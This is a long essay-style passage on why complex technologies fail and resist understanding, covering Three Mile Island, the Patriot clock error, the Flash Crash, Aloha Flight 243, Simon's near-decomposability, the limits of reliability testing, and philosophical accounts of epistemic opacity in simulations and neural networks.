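Specific warnings preceded the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators cut back the injection of water, as those at Three Mile Island later did. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of its power, and someone closed off the valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with similar equipment. Separately, Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at another utility, worked out on paper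 how a rising pressurizer level could mislead operators while the core lost water. His analysis reached both the company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government body that oversees nuclear plants, but neither warned the plant operators.

Perrow knew of these warnings and thought they proved little. Plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety problems each year, and it was clear only in hindsight which ones mattered. The memo circulated in the company for months, partly because some experts feared its advice would cause the overfilling that operators had learned to avoid. Even if the operators had received it, they would have had to realize they were in the kind of accident it described.

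Hopkins has the stronger argument about prediction, because at least one engineer had foreseen the dangerous combination. The case also fits Perrow's later definition badly. In 2012 he reserved the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to be safe, but in 2001 he had written that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard. Perrow is more convincing about the control room. The knowledge in an engineer's memo did not help the operators, and although better management could have made such failures rarer, it would not have ensured that the right memo always reached the right person in time.

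Twelve years later, a software error caused a deadlier accident in much the same way. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery should have intercepted it. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but it stored the number 0.1 with a tiny rounding error, of about 0.000000095 seconds. The error grew with every count:

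100 hours = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

The Patriot battery had been running for about 100 hours, and its clock had drifted by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the computer looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

Specialists already knew about the problem and had written a correction. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, explains that they had not made it a priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The study concludes that the accident was not "normal", since people understood its cause and had a remedy. It attributes the accident to the distance between the soldiers and the contractor's programmers. When the military buys software in the usual way, users can comment on it only near the end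 of the process, when changes are expensive. One study of military aviation mishaps found that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that matter for safety are made at the basic concept stage.

At Dhahran, the programmers knew how the clock behaved, and the soldiers knew how long they had left the system running. The clock's behavior and the long running time were dangerous only in combination. A group understands an artifact only if its members can combine what they know when they need to, and neither the Army nor Babcock & Wilcox had a reliable way to do this. These failures differ from epistemic accidents, which happen when a reasonable engineering belief turns out to be false.

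### Measuring complexity and coupling

Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgment rather than measurement. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), by Frederick Wolf, noted that very few people had tested the theory since Perrow published it. Wolf tested it on refineries and chemical plants. Refineries suit such a test well because they do similar work with similar dangers, and there are enough to compare.

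Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. He compared how often each refinery accidentally released hazardous substances with the resources available to it, which he treated as a sign of how much slack it had. The two were related, with a p-value of .01. If resources and releases were unrelated, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance in about one in 100 such studies.

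Wolf concludes that tight coupling may come from managers' budgets as well as the chemistry of refining. If so, competition can make a plant more dangerous without any change in its design, because spare staff, parts and time look like waste until something goes wrong. Perrow makes a similar point about owners who run plants "hotter, faster, bigger" to keep up with rivals, and the second premise of the argument describes the same pressure.

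But Wolf's result does not show that normal accidents are inevitable. A release might come from a single corroded pipe, which Perrow would call a component failure. A refinery short of money may also have older pipes and less experienced staff, which could cause releases whether or not its parts interact in surprising ways.

Leveson and colleagues tried a simpler test, comparing the chart with the accident records of whole industries. Nuclear weapons and airliners are in the most dangerous corner, yet no weapon has gone off by accident and airlines are very safe. Mining is in a safer part of the chart but has killed many people. They also mention refineries and chemical plants as dangerous kinds of manufacturing, although Perrow put chemical plants among the complex, tightly coupled systems.

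Perrow's theory covers only accidents in which failures interact, and he always said that ordinary component failures were far more common. Large numbers of mining deaths from well-understood causes therefore don't contradict it. But this narrow scope also means that the theory explains few of the disasters that made people worry about technology. By Perrow's own account, Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and Fukushima were not normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes.

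He also admitted in a footnote that his reasoning might be circular. He may have inferred that a system was simple or loosely coupled from the fact that it had few accidents, and then used those traits to explain why it had so few. Leveson and her colleagues would avoid this by examining particular designs instead of whole industries, because two nuclear plants can differ greatly in how closely their parts depend on one another.

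Their other main criticism is that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. Reliability does not guarantee safety, because an accident may happen when every part works as specified, and employees may reliably meet their production targets by taking risks. For example, the light at Three Mile Island correctly showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position, so a more reliable light would have misled the operators just as much.

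Perrow defines normal accidents in terms of failures, so accidents in which no part failed don't fit his definition well. His central idea still holds, because people can also be surprised by how working parts interact.

A good safety record is also weak evidence when disasters need several conditions at once. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The United States government later counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but each lacked some condition, such as a nearby crowd or the right wind. Companies that judged their plants by the number of deaths would have seen nothing wrong. Europeans who ate untreated maize missed its harm in a similar way, though that harm was slow rather than rare.

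### Markets and AI systems

Computers can remove the slack that gives people time to think, but they don't always. Before January 1, 2000, many experts feared that programs storing years as two digits would fail together and set off a worldwide chain of breakdowns. Programmers repaired most of these programs, and the remaining failures stayed isolated. Perrow took this as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

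A more worrying example from financial markets is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. American share prices, already down about 4 percent that day, fell another 5 or 6 percent within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. The two federal agencies that regulate these markets published their explanation nearly five months later. A large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share-price index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the trading in the previous minute, whatever the price.

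High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. This raised trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster, although the extra volume did not mean there were more willing buyers. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Other firms switched off their programs because the prices looked wrong, which left even fewer buyers. A few shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000.

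Then the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. The pause added slack, as Perrow would have recommended, and did not require anyone to understand what was happening.

The Flash Crash illustrates Leveson's point better than Perrow's original definition, because no program had to malfunction to cause it. Each firm could know its own program thoroughly without knowing how it would behave among the others, because rivals keep their programs secret. The official explanation was also incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

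Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, apply Perrow's chart to AI. They consider neural networks complex because the networks are hard to interpret. Older translation programs worked in stages, and programmers could check the output of each stage before passing it on. A modern network does the whole job at once, without those checkpoints. Bianchi and colleagues judged AI to be loosely coupled, since few systems at the time connected one AI model to another. They expected this to change, and it has. Companies now use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, in teams whose members pass work to one another.

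Bianchi and colleagues add two features to the two Perrow identified. AI is widely available, whereas few organizations can build a reactor, so an AI accident can start almost anywhere. AI is also incomplete, meaning that a model works well on some inputs and badly on others, and its makers may not know which. They also claim that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had described, although Perrow blamed management for it.

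Their main example is a self-driving car that takes instructions through a language model, a program trained to produce and interpret text. If the model can operate the brakes and steering directly, the car acts on any sentence the model misunderstands. They suggest requiring the passenger to confirm each instruction on a screen first. Like the exchange's five-second pause, this loosens the coupling without making either program easier to understand. It works only if the passenger has time to read the screen and knows enough to notice a mistake. A manufacturer that wants a smoother ride also has a reason to leave this step out.

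## Why testing cannot reveal everything about a complex design

An airliner or a large computer program has far more parts than one person can keep in mind. People can still design and repair such things because someone working on one part can usually ignore the details of the others. Herbert Simon, who studied organizations and human problem solving, explained what makes this possible in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He was looking for properties shared by very different kinds of complex systems.

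### Near-decomposability

A system is nearly decomposable if its parts form groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

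Over a few hours, each room behaves almost as if the others did not exist. Over days, the other rooms affect it, but only through their average temperature. An observer can therefore soon follow the building's temperature with just one thermometer per room. Programmers rely on the same principle when they use a module that sorts a list of names. They need to know what the module takes in and gives back, but not how it sorts.

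Simon used a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why such systems are common. Their watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten larger units, so he loses very little work when he is interrupted. Simon estimated that if they have a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted each time they add a part, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon thought that systems built from stable units are common in nature for the same reason.

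The story gives no reason to expect such units in designs produced by automated search, because a computer stores every design whole and loses no work when interrupted. Simon also suspected that people notice nearly decomposable systems partly because they can understand them. Complex systems without this structure, he wrote, "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". Thompson's evolved circuit and the computer-designed radio chips fit that description well.

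### How many cases there are to test

A group of n parts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each part can be on or off, the group has 2ⁿ possible combinations. For 30 settings, this gives:

pairs: 30 × 29 / 2 = 435

combinations: 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

A tester who tried one combination of 30 on/off settings per second would need 34 years to try them all, and a 31st setting would double that time. If the settings form three groups of ten that do not affect one another, the tester can check each group separately, which takes 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 tests, or 51 minutes. If a later change lets two of the groups affect each other, the number of tests rises to 2²⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 1,049,600, which takes about 12 days.

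The University of Colorado's *Chapter 8*, a set of notes on Simon's essay, describes a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief would have to try, on average, half of the 100¹⁰ combinations. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 tries.

Testing is usually less hopeless than these figures suggest. Eight well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations of every pair among 30 on-off settings, and many faults depend on only one or two settings. But those eight tests can easily miss a fault that appears only when five particular settings coincide, and such rare faults matter most in systems that must hardly ever fail. In *Design for Validation*, NASA researchers Johnson and Butler concluded that engineers can analyze a system's reliability accurately only if few parts interact and their failures affect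 one another in simple ways.

### Additions, special cases and connections

A program that starts out with well-separated modules may lose that separation over time, as the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman describes in *Overcomplicated* (2016). According to *The Rise of the Kluges* (2023), a Wall Street Journal review of the book, people add features and layers to a working system, connect it to other systems, and make it cover more and more "edge cases", rare events that it must handle even though they hardly affect its overall performance. The result is a kluge, a system that works but is clumsily put together.

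Suppose someone adds a student discount to a shop's pricing program. Later the refund module has to account for the discount, so that students do not get back more than they paid. Then the tax rate changes, and both modules need a special rule for goods that customers bought before the change and return after it. Each addition is sensible, but each is like a hole in a wall between Simon's rooms. After enough of them, a programmer can no longer change the discount without considering the details of refunds and taxes.

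In the 1970s, Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied how IBM's operating system OS/360 grew from one release to the next. Lehman later formulated what programmers now call Lehman's laws. One is that people must keep adapting a program they use in the real world, or it becomes less satisfactory. Another is that a program grows more complex as people change it, unless they do extra work to keep it simple.

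Arbesman is more pessimistic than Lehman. A review on BINUS University's website quotes his view that nearly everything people do with technology leads "away from elegance and understandability", and reports that he thinks they should accept this. His evidence includes three failures on July 8, 2015. The Daily Beast's *Tech's Not Our God. Or Our Devil* (2016), an extract from his book, recounts that United Airlines grounded its planes that day, the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading, and The Wall Street Journal's website went down. People suspected a cyberattack, but the airline later blamed a faulty router and the exchange a software update.

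Such episodes show that people can lose track of their systems for some hours, but not that this is inevitable. Lehman's law allows for an exception when people work to reduce a program's complexity, and programmers know how to restore the separation between modules. But this work takes time and doesn't change what the program does. A manager who has to choose between it and a new feature can sell only the feature, which creates the pressure described in the argument's second premise.

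### A billion hours

If nobody can follow all the interactions in a program, its makers might still run it for a long time and count the failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), explain why this does not work for the most dangerous applications. A common requirement for such systems is no more than one failure in a billion hours. The expected length of a test is:

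test time = average time between failures × failures observed / copies tested

Suppose a rule allows a program one failure per billion hours. If a program just meets that limit, testers running one copy would wait an average of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to see a failure. With ten copies, they would wait about 11,400 years. Even a billion hours without a failure would prove little, since a program that fails twice as often as the rule allows would have about one chance in seven of passing.

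Butler and Finelli considered ways around this problem. One is to track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to project the trend. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program had only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

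One way to make software more reliable is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. The calculation works only if the failures have separate causes, and showing that they do would require as much testing as measuring the system's reliability directly.

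The argument is strongest for programs that respond to the world many times a second, such as flight controls. If a program makes one decision a day and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, testing would take little more than a year. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

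Computing has become so much cheaper since 1993 that a company could now run a million copies of a program in simulation and collect a billion hours of testing in six weeks. But the simulation would include only the weather, traffic and sensor faults that its makers had thought of. Mathematical proof has a similar limit. It can establish that a program meets its specification under all billion combinations of 30 on/off settings, but the people who write the specification may be wrong about the world.

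### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On April 28, 1988, a Boeing 737 on a short flight between Hawaiian islands lost 18 feet of its roof at 24,000 feet, leaving first-class passengers in the open air. The pilots landed on Maui, but one flight attendant died and 65 people were injured. John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers and regulators come to trust machines, uses the flight in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) to define what he calls an epistemic accident. Such an accident happens because a technological assumption proves false even though people had good reasons to hold it.

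Engineers knew that some early 737s had flaws that led to cracks in the skin. They believed these cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them long before they became dangerous. They also believed a break would stay small, because metal strips called tear straps divided the fuselage into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn aside, opening a flap of skin that would let the air out safely. The design allowed for breaks up to 40 inches long, because engineers thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade.

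These beliefs rested on decades of experience with aluminum aircraft and on extensive tests. Boeing pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many cycles as it expected a 737 to go through in its working life, and no major cracks appeared. It also drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, and the skin flapped open as planned. Later it tested an old airframe, which behaved as Boeing's engineers had calculated.

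On Flight 243, many cracks, each almost too small to see, had formed around the rivets along a single seam. They suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, which the tear straps could not stop. Engineers had known about such small cracks but had not thought they could join so quickly.

The tests had missed this because Boeing's engineers thought the number of pressurizations mattered most. The test fuselage was new, properly glued and kept in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had spent years in warm, salty air. Poor gluing at the factory had let salt water get between its metal sheets, and the resulting corrosion pushed the sheets apart and strained the rivets.

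Engineers would have needed to test a badly glued fuselage in sea air for nearly 20 years to catch the problem. They could have done this if they had known to, but they could not have tested every other possible combination of flaw, climate and age. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. A test must resemble the real world in every way that matters, but testers can only guess which ways matter. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, finds the same difficulty in a much simpler test, firing dead birds into a running jet engine. Regulators chose a speed of 200 knots because they thought faster birds would strain the blades less. Some critics argued that aircraft often hit birds at higher speeds, and an association of airline pilots questioned whether anyone had proved the claim about strain.

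American investigators of the Flight 243 accident instead blamed the airline's maintenance program for failing to find the damage. Aloha replied that it had followed all the rules. Inadequate inspections and the engineers' false belief may both explain the accident. Better inspections could have saved the aircraft despite the false belief, but that belief explains why a missed crack led to the loss of the roof instead of opening a small flap.

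Downer says that his argument does not depend on this case. If some accidents result from false beliefs, and even the best-founded beliefs are uncertain, then some accidents must be epistemic. We can infer from this that such accidents very likely happen, but not how common they are. Downer thinks that many, perhaps most, accidents have avoidable organizational causes.

### Epistemic and normal accidents compared

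Downer compares epistemic accidents with Perrow's normal accidents on several points:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Familiar small failures combine | A reasonable belief is false |
| Could experts foresee it? | No | No |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Likely to happen again? | Not in the same way | Yes, until people correct the belief |
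| Challenges engineering theory? | Rarely | Yes |
| Helps prevent later accidents? | Very little | A great deal |

Engineers learn nothing new about valves when one sticks, but Flight 243 changed how they think about fatigue and inspect old aircraft. If the aircraft had disappeared into the ocean, others would probably have failed in the same way. This had already happened with the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. One broke up and sank in 1954, and investigators could not work out why. After another broke up later that year, they discovered that stress had built up at the corners of the square windows. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

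Downer's claim that normal accidents rarely recur is less convincing. Three Mile Island is his main example, but much the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant 18 months earlier. Either such combinations of failures recur and can teach people something, or Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. The contrast in the table is probably a matter of degree.

### Why airliners are safe anyway

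By this reasoning, airliners should be much more dangerous than they are. American regulators require an average of at least a billion flight hours between failures of each critical system. No test can demonstrate this before an aircraft enters service, but airlines fly so many hours that their records eventually show whether the estimated reliability was right, and it usually was. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that the industry achieved this reliability mainly by means other than tests and calculations.

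Downer thinks that when regulators approve a "new" airliner, they are mostly judging how well its predecessors have flown. Airliners of similar design have flown for decades, and their makers change them slowly. Airlines wanted lighter materials and electronic controls to save fuel, but manufacturers waited until air forces had used both for decades. After each crash, investigators look for the cause, sometimes spending years searching the ocean floor, and engineers use the findings to correct the design. Slow change matters because a lesson about one kind of rivet is useless to a company that no longer uses that rivet.

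His contrasting example is Concorde, a supersonic airliner with new wings, new alloys and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000, which is at least ten times the rate of ordinary airliners. But one crash is weak evidence about a rate. Concorde's true risk may have been much lower or higher, and it made too few flights for anyone to find out.

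Regulators also depend on the people who know a design best. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new American airliners, lets manufacturers' experienced engineers do much of the checking. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of these engineers per member of the FAA's certification staff rose from about three to 11. For the advanced computer systems of the Boeing 747-400, the FAA delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of the test plans because its staff did not know the systems well enough. Downer concludes that because the FAA cannot assess the aircraft itself, it largely assesses whether the engineers can be trusted.

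This arrangement works only while manufacturers deserve the trust. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had left out the bolts. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer does not count this as a "rational accident", his current term for an accident that follows from reasonable beliefs, because it could easily have been prevented. He sees it as a sign that Boeing's managers no longer value the slow and expensive practices behind its safety record. If he is right, the effects of this change may take decades to appear.

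### Technologies without a long record

Nuclear reactors lack the long operating experience with similar designs that makes airliners safe. About 400 reactors were operating in 2011, of several basic types, and engineers had adapted many of them to local conditions. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would have accumulated only about a tenth of the hours needed to confirm the reliability regulators require. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts in other countries said that their own reactors were different. If so, they can learn little about their own reactors from either the accidents or the accident-free years of other reactors.

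Living things can be harder to test because they spread. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) describes a soil bacterium that a German company altered in the 1990s to turn plant waste into alcohol. The initial American safety tests used sterile soil. Researchers in Oregon then added the bacterium to soil with its normal microbes, and wheat growing there died within two weeks. One of them, Elaine Ingham, later warned that the bacterium might have destroyed crops around the world. Other scientists disputed this, and she withdrew a claim that the government had approved field trials. The danger may have been much smaller than she feared, but tests in sterile soil could not have shown whether it existed.

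Software can accumulate operating hours much faster than a reactor can. An app that a million people use for an hour a day reaches a billion hours in less than three years. But its maker may release a new version every few weeks, so those hours are spread across dozens of slightly different programs. Self-driving cars and AI models have the same problem, and it is worse when a company retrains a neural network, because one round of training can change billions of weights.

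Failures of AI systems may also be harder to learn from. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* treats rigorous failure analysis as essential to making these systems safer. After Flight 243, investigators could state the false belief behind the accident in a sentence, and every manufacturer could use that finding. When a neural network mistakes a truck for the sky, its makers can add pictures of trucks to the training data and check whether the mistake disappears, but they may never learn what caused it or which other mistakes have the same cause.

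### Code that nobody has read

AI models now write a large share of new software. Typically, a person describes what a program should do, the model writes it and runs some tests, and the person checks whether the result works. Reading the code takes much longer than checking the result. Suppose a company's AI agents write 30,000 lines in a day, and a careful programmer can read 300 lines an hour. Reading one day's output would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The company can slow the agents down, read a sample, or rely on the tests.

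Unread code is not an unintelligible artifact in the strict sense. Unlike a neural network's weights, it is written in a language that people designed to be readable, so as long as there are skilled programmers, one of them could study it and explain it. But that is little help to someone who must repair a failing program within minutes if understanding it would take two weeks.

Tests are a weaker safeguard if the same model writes both the program and the tests. Suppose a hospital asks for a list of current patients, and the model assumes that this includes people who went home this morning. Its tests will probably make the same assumption, so the program will pass. A second model may catch the mistake, but Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to count on it, especially if both models were trained on much the same data.

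AI agents also make it easy to replace old code, which can lose the lessons built into it. A strange line may have been added after a failure ten years ago that nobody now remembers. An agent that sees no purpose in the line may remove it and allow the failure to happen again. Airliner manufacturers avoid this by changing little and recording the reason for each change.

The same agents could do the work needed to limit the growing complexity that Lehman's law describes. They can separate tangled modules, write down the reason for each special case, and produce proofs that a computer can check. Programmers often put off these tasks for lack of time. A company could use the agents to make its software easier to understand than it has ever been, though its customers would see no difference on the screen.

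## Opacity: processes whose steps cannot all be known

A programmer with enough time could read a program that an AI model wrote, even if nobody has. Other processes have more steps than anyone could follow in a lifetime. Philosophers of science call these processes epistemically opaque, and took up the subject when scientists began to rely on computer simulations. Opacity of this kind differs from unintelligibility, because people can understand why a process works without being able to follow it, and can follow every step without understanding it.

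### Humphreys's definition

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. It has a weaker and a stronger form:

- A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if, at t, X does not know every epistemically relevant element of it.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know every such element.

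A process is opaque in the weaker sense to anyone who does not know every element of it, so most processes are opaque to most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives bookbinding as an example. The definition of the stronger form includes no time, because waiting or studying would not make every element known.

A trade secret is opaque only in the weaker sense. A soft-drink company's recipe may be opaque to a new employee until a colleague shows it to her. It remains opaque to customers, but nothing about human nature prevents them from learning it.

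A long simulation is different. Suppose a climate simulation performs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, which is not many for a supercomputer, and someone checks one per second without ever sleeping:

10¹⁵ seconds ÷ 31,536,000 seconds per year ≈ 32 million years

Humphreys concludes that such simulations are essentially opaque to every human being. He thinks this opacity was new in the 1940s, when electronic computers first let scientists automate the steps from a theory to its results.

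In an earlier book Humphreys attributed opacity to the speed of computers, and suggested that a process would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for someone to examine each step. The philosopher Kathleen Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that the obstacles are the number of steps and the way they interact. She rejects speed as an obstacle because people can study a fast calculation afterwards from its logs. Someone who had checked every line might still not see how the lines together produce the result.

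Whether a trained neural network is essentially opaque depends on what counts as a relevant element. If every multiplication counts, a large network is in the same position as the climate simulation. But someone who wants to know why the network labeled a photograph "dog" cares about the factors that led to the label, such as fur or ears. The network's makers don't know most of these factors, so it is opaque to them, but nobody has shown that they could never learn them.

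In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that this vagueness is a serious flaw in the definition. If the elements of a simulation are large, such as the state of the whole atmosphere at each hour, a scientist can know something about all of them because there are so few. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Either way, the simulation might not be opaque by Humphreys's definition.

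Beisbart proposes instead that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is closer to what comprehension requires. A physicist can explain why a simulated planet stays in its orbit without checking the arithmetic. A student could work through a network of 50 weights by hand, get the right answer, and still have no idea why those weights produce it.

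### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. All three could apply to a bank's program for deciding on loans. The bank may keep the program secret. If a court makes the bank publish it, a rejected applicant may lack the training to read it. And if the program is a neural network, even the bank's engineers may be unable to explain why it rejected the applicant, because of its size and how it was trained. Burrell described this third reason as a mismatch between mathematical optimization over a huge number of quantities and the way people reason.

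Disclosure removes secrecy, and education or an expert adviser can make up for a lack of training, but none of these helps much with opacity that comes from scale and method. Only this last source bears on the argument's first premise, because in the other two cases somebody does understand the program. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the three sources apart, since a company that refuses to explain its product may be keeping a secret or may be unable to explain it.

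Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit to the definition of opacity: a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. He leaves open whether this is due to physical reality or to someone's judgment that examining the steps would cost too much. By this standard, the reactor at Three Mile Island was opaque to its operators, though investigators later reconstructed the accident in detail. A company can also make a process opaque in this sense by not paying anyone to study it.

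### Three kinds of transparency

Creel divides transparency, the opposite of opacity, into three kinds according to what a person knows about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules the program uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, including the machine and data used.

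A small network that labels photographs can be transparent in one way and opaque in others. Suppose an engineer has a complete log of the network labeling a picture "cat". That run is fully transparent to her because she knows the computer, the picture and the response of every unit. But she cannot state the rule the network uses to separate cats from dogs, or say how much each unit contributes to following it. To predict the label for the next picture, she would have to do the whole calculation again.

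Each kind of knowledge helps people find different mistakes. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map galaxies, did the same calculation with two standard software packages. They knew what both were supposed to compute, but they had to compare the results to find coding errors that other cosmologists had missed. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can change stored data by flipping a 0 to a 1. Someone who studied only the algorithm and the code would not find this fault, because both may be correct.

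A demand for transparency is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what kind. If the bank publishes the code that trained its network, the applicant learns how the network was trained, but not the rule it used to reject her.

### Can a good record replace insight?

Humphreys thought that people should stop insisting on transparency where they cannot remove opacity. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) explain how scientists could still have good reason to believe a simulation's results. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A lucky cup from a bad machine is little evidence that the next will be good, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes another likely, and the drinker doesn't need to know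 how the machine works.

People who trusted oracles also cited past successes. The Stanford Encyclopedia article reports a demand by the philosophers John Symons and Ramón Alvarado that any theory of trust in simulations explain how a scientist differs from a believer in oracles. Durán and Formanek's answer is that scientists have four kinds of support:

- Verification and validation. Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing its results with measurements.
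- Robustness analysis, which means finding out whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- The history of successes and failures with similar simulations.
- The judgment of experts, which they consider much weaker than verification.

They also require reasons to think each kind of support is reliable, and they admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

The list describes well why people trust weather forecasts, but it supports trust in simulations better than trust in neural networks. To verify a simulation, someone has to know which equations it should solve. Nobody has such equations for recognizing a dog, so the makers of a network rely more on comparing its answers with known ones, and calling the network reliable then means little more than that its answers have been right so far.

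Opponents answer that a track record covers only conditions like those already encountered. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested this on a network that recognized vehicles perfectly in their usual positions. When they rotated computer models of the same vehicles, the network misclassified 97 percent of the possible poses, and it labeled an overturned school bus a snowplow.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses Humphreys's own objection to trust based on success rates, which is that an error can be too rare to affect the success rate and still be so serious that people should stop trusting the process. Durán's main example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. The new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity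 produced a number too large for the 16 bits the software allowed.

Durán replies that people should first find out whether such an error was a fluke. If the same serious error appears when they run the algorithm again under similar conditions, it is almost certainly systematic, and one of their grounds for trust was inadequate, incorrect or missing. They can then limit their trust. For example, they might still rely on a face-recognition program, but not for people wearing surgical masks, which many people wore during the COVID-19 pandemic.

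This advice is sensible after an error, but anyone who gives it concedes much of the opponents' point. Before the first serious error, somebody still has to guess which conditions matter, as Boeing's engineers did when they tested a new fuselage in dry air. Ariane 5 is a poor example of the dangers of opacity. Its engineers could read the software but relied on its good record instead, and Durán notes that formal verification would have caught the mistake.

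Counting successes can also be difficult. Symons and the computer scientist Jack Horner argue that mistakes in software are not spread randomly, so a sample of a program's behavior may be a poor guide to the rest. An accurate record also requires someone to notice the failures. Creel describes a proposal to use neural networks at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, to help choose which collisions to keep. Some physicists called the change "a nightmare". The detector registers 600 million collisions per second and saves about 100. If the network wrongly discarded the first signs of an unknown particle, that failure would not appear in any record, because the data would be gone.

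People can discover that a program's good record rests on the wrong basis without understanding every step the program takes. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad program to tell huskies from wolves. The wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it learned to look for snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers, eight of them correct, and ten students said they would trust it. After the students saw which parts of each picture had determined the answer, only three still trusted it.

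### Drugs whose mechanism nobody knew

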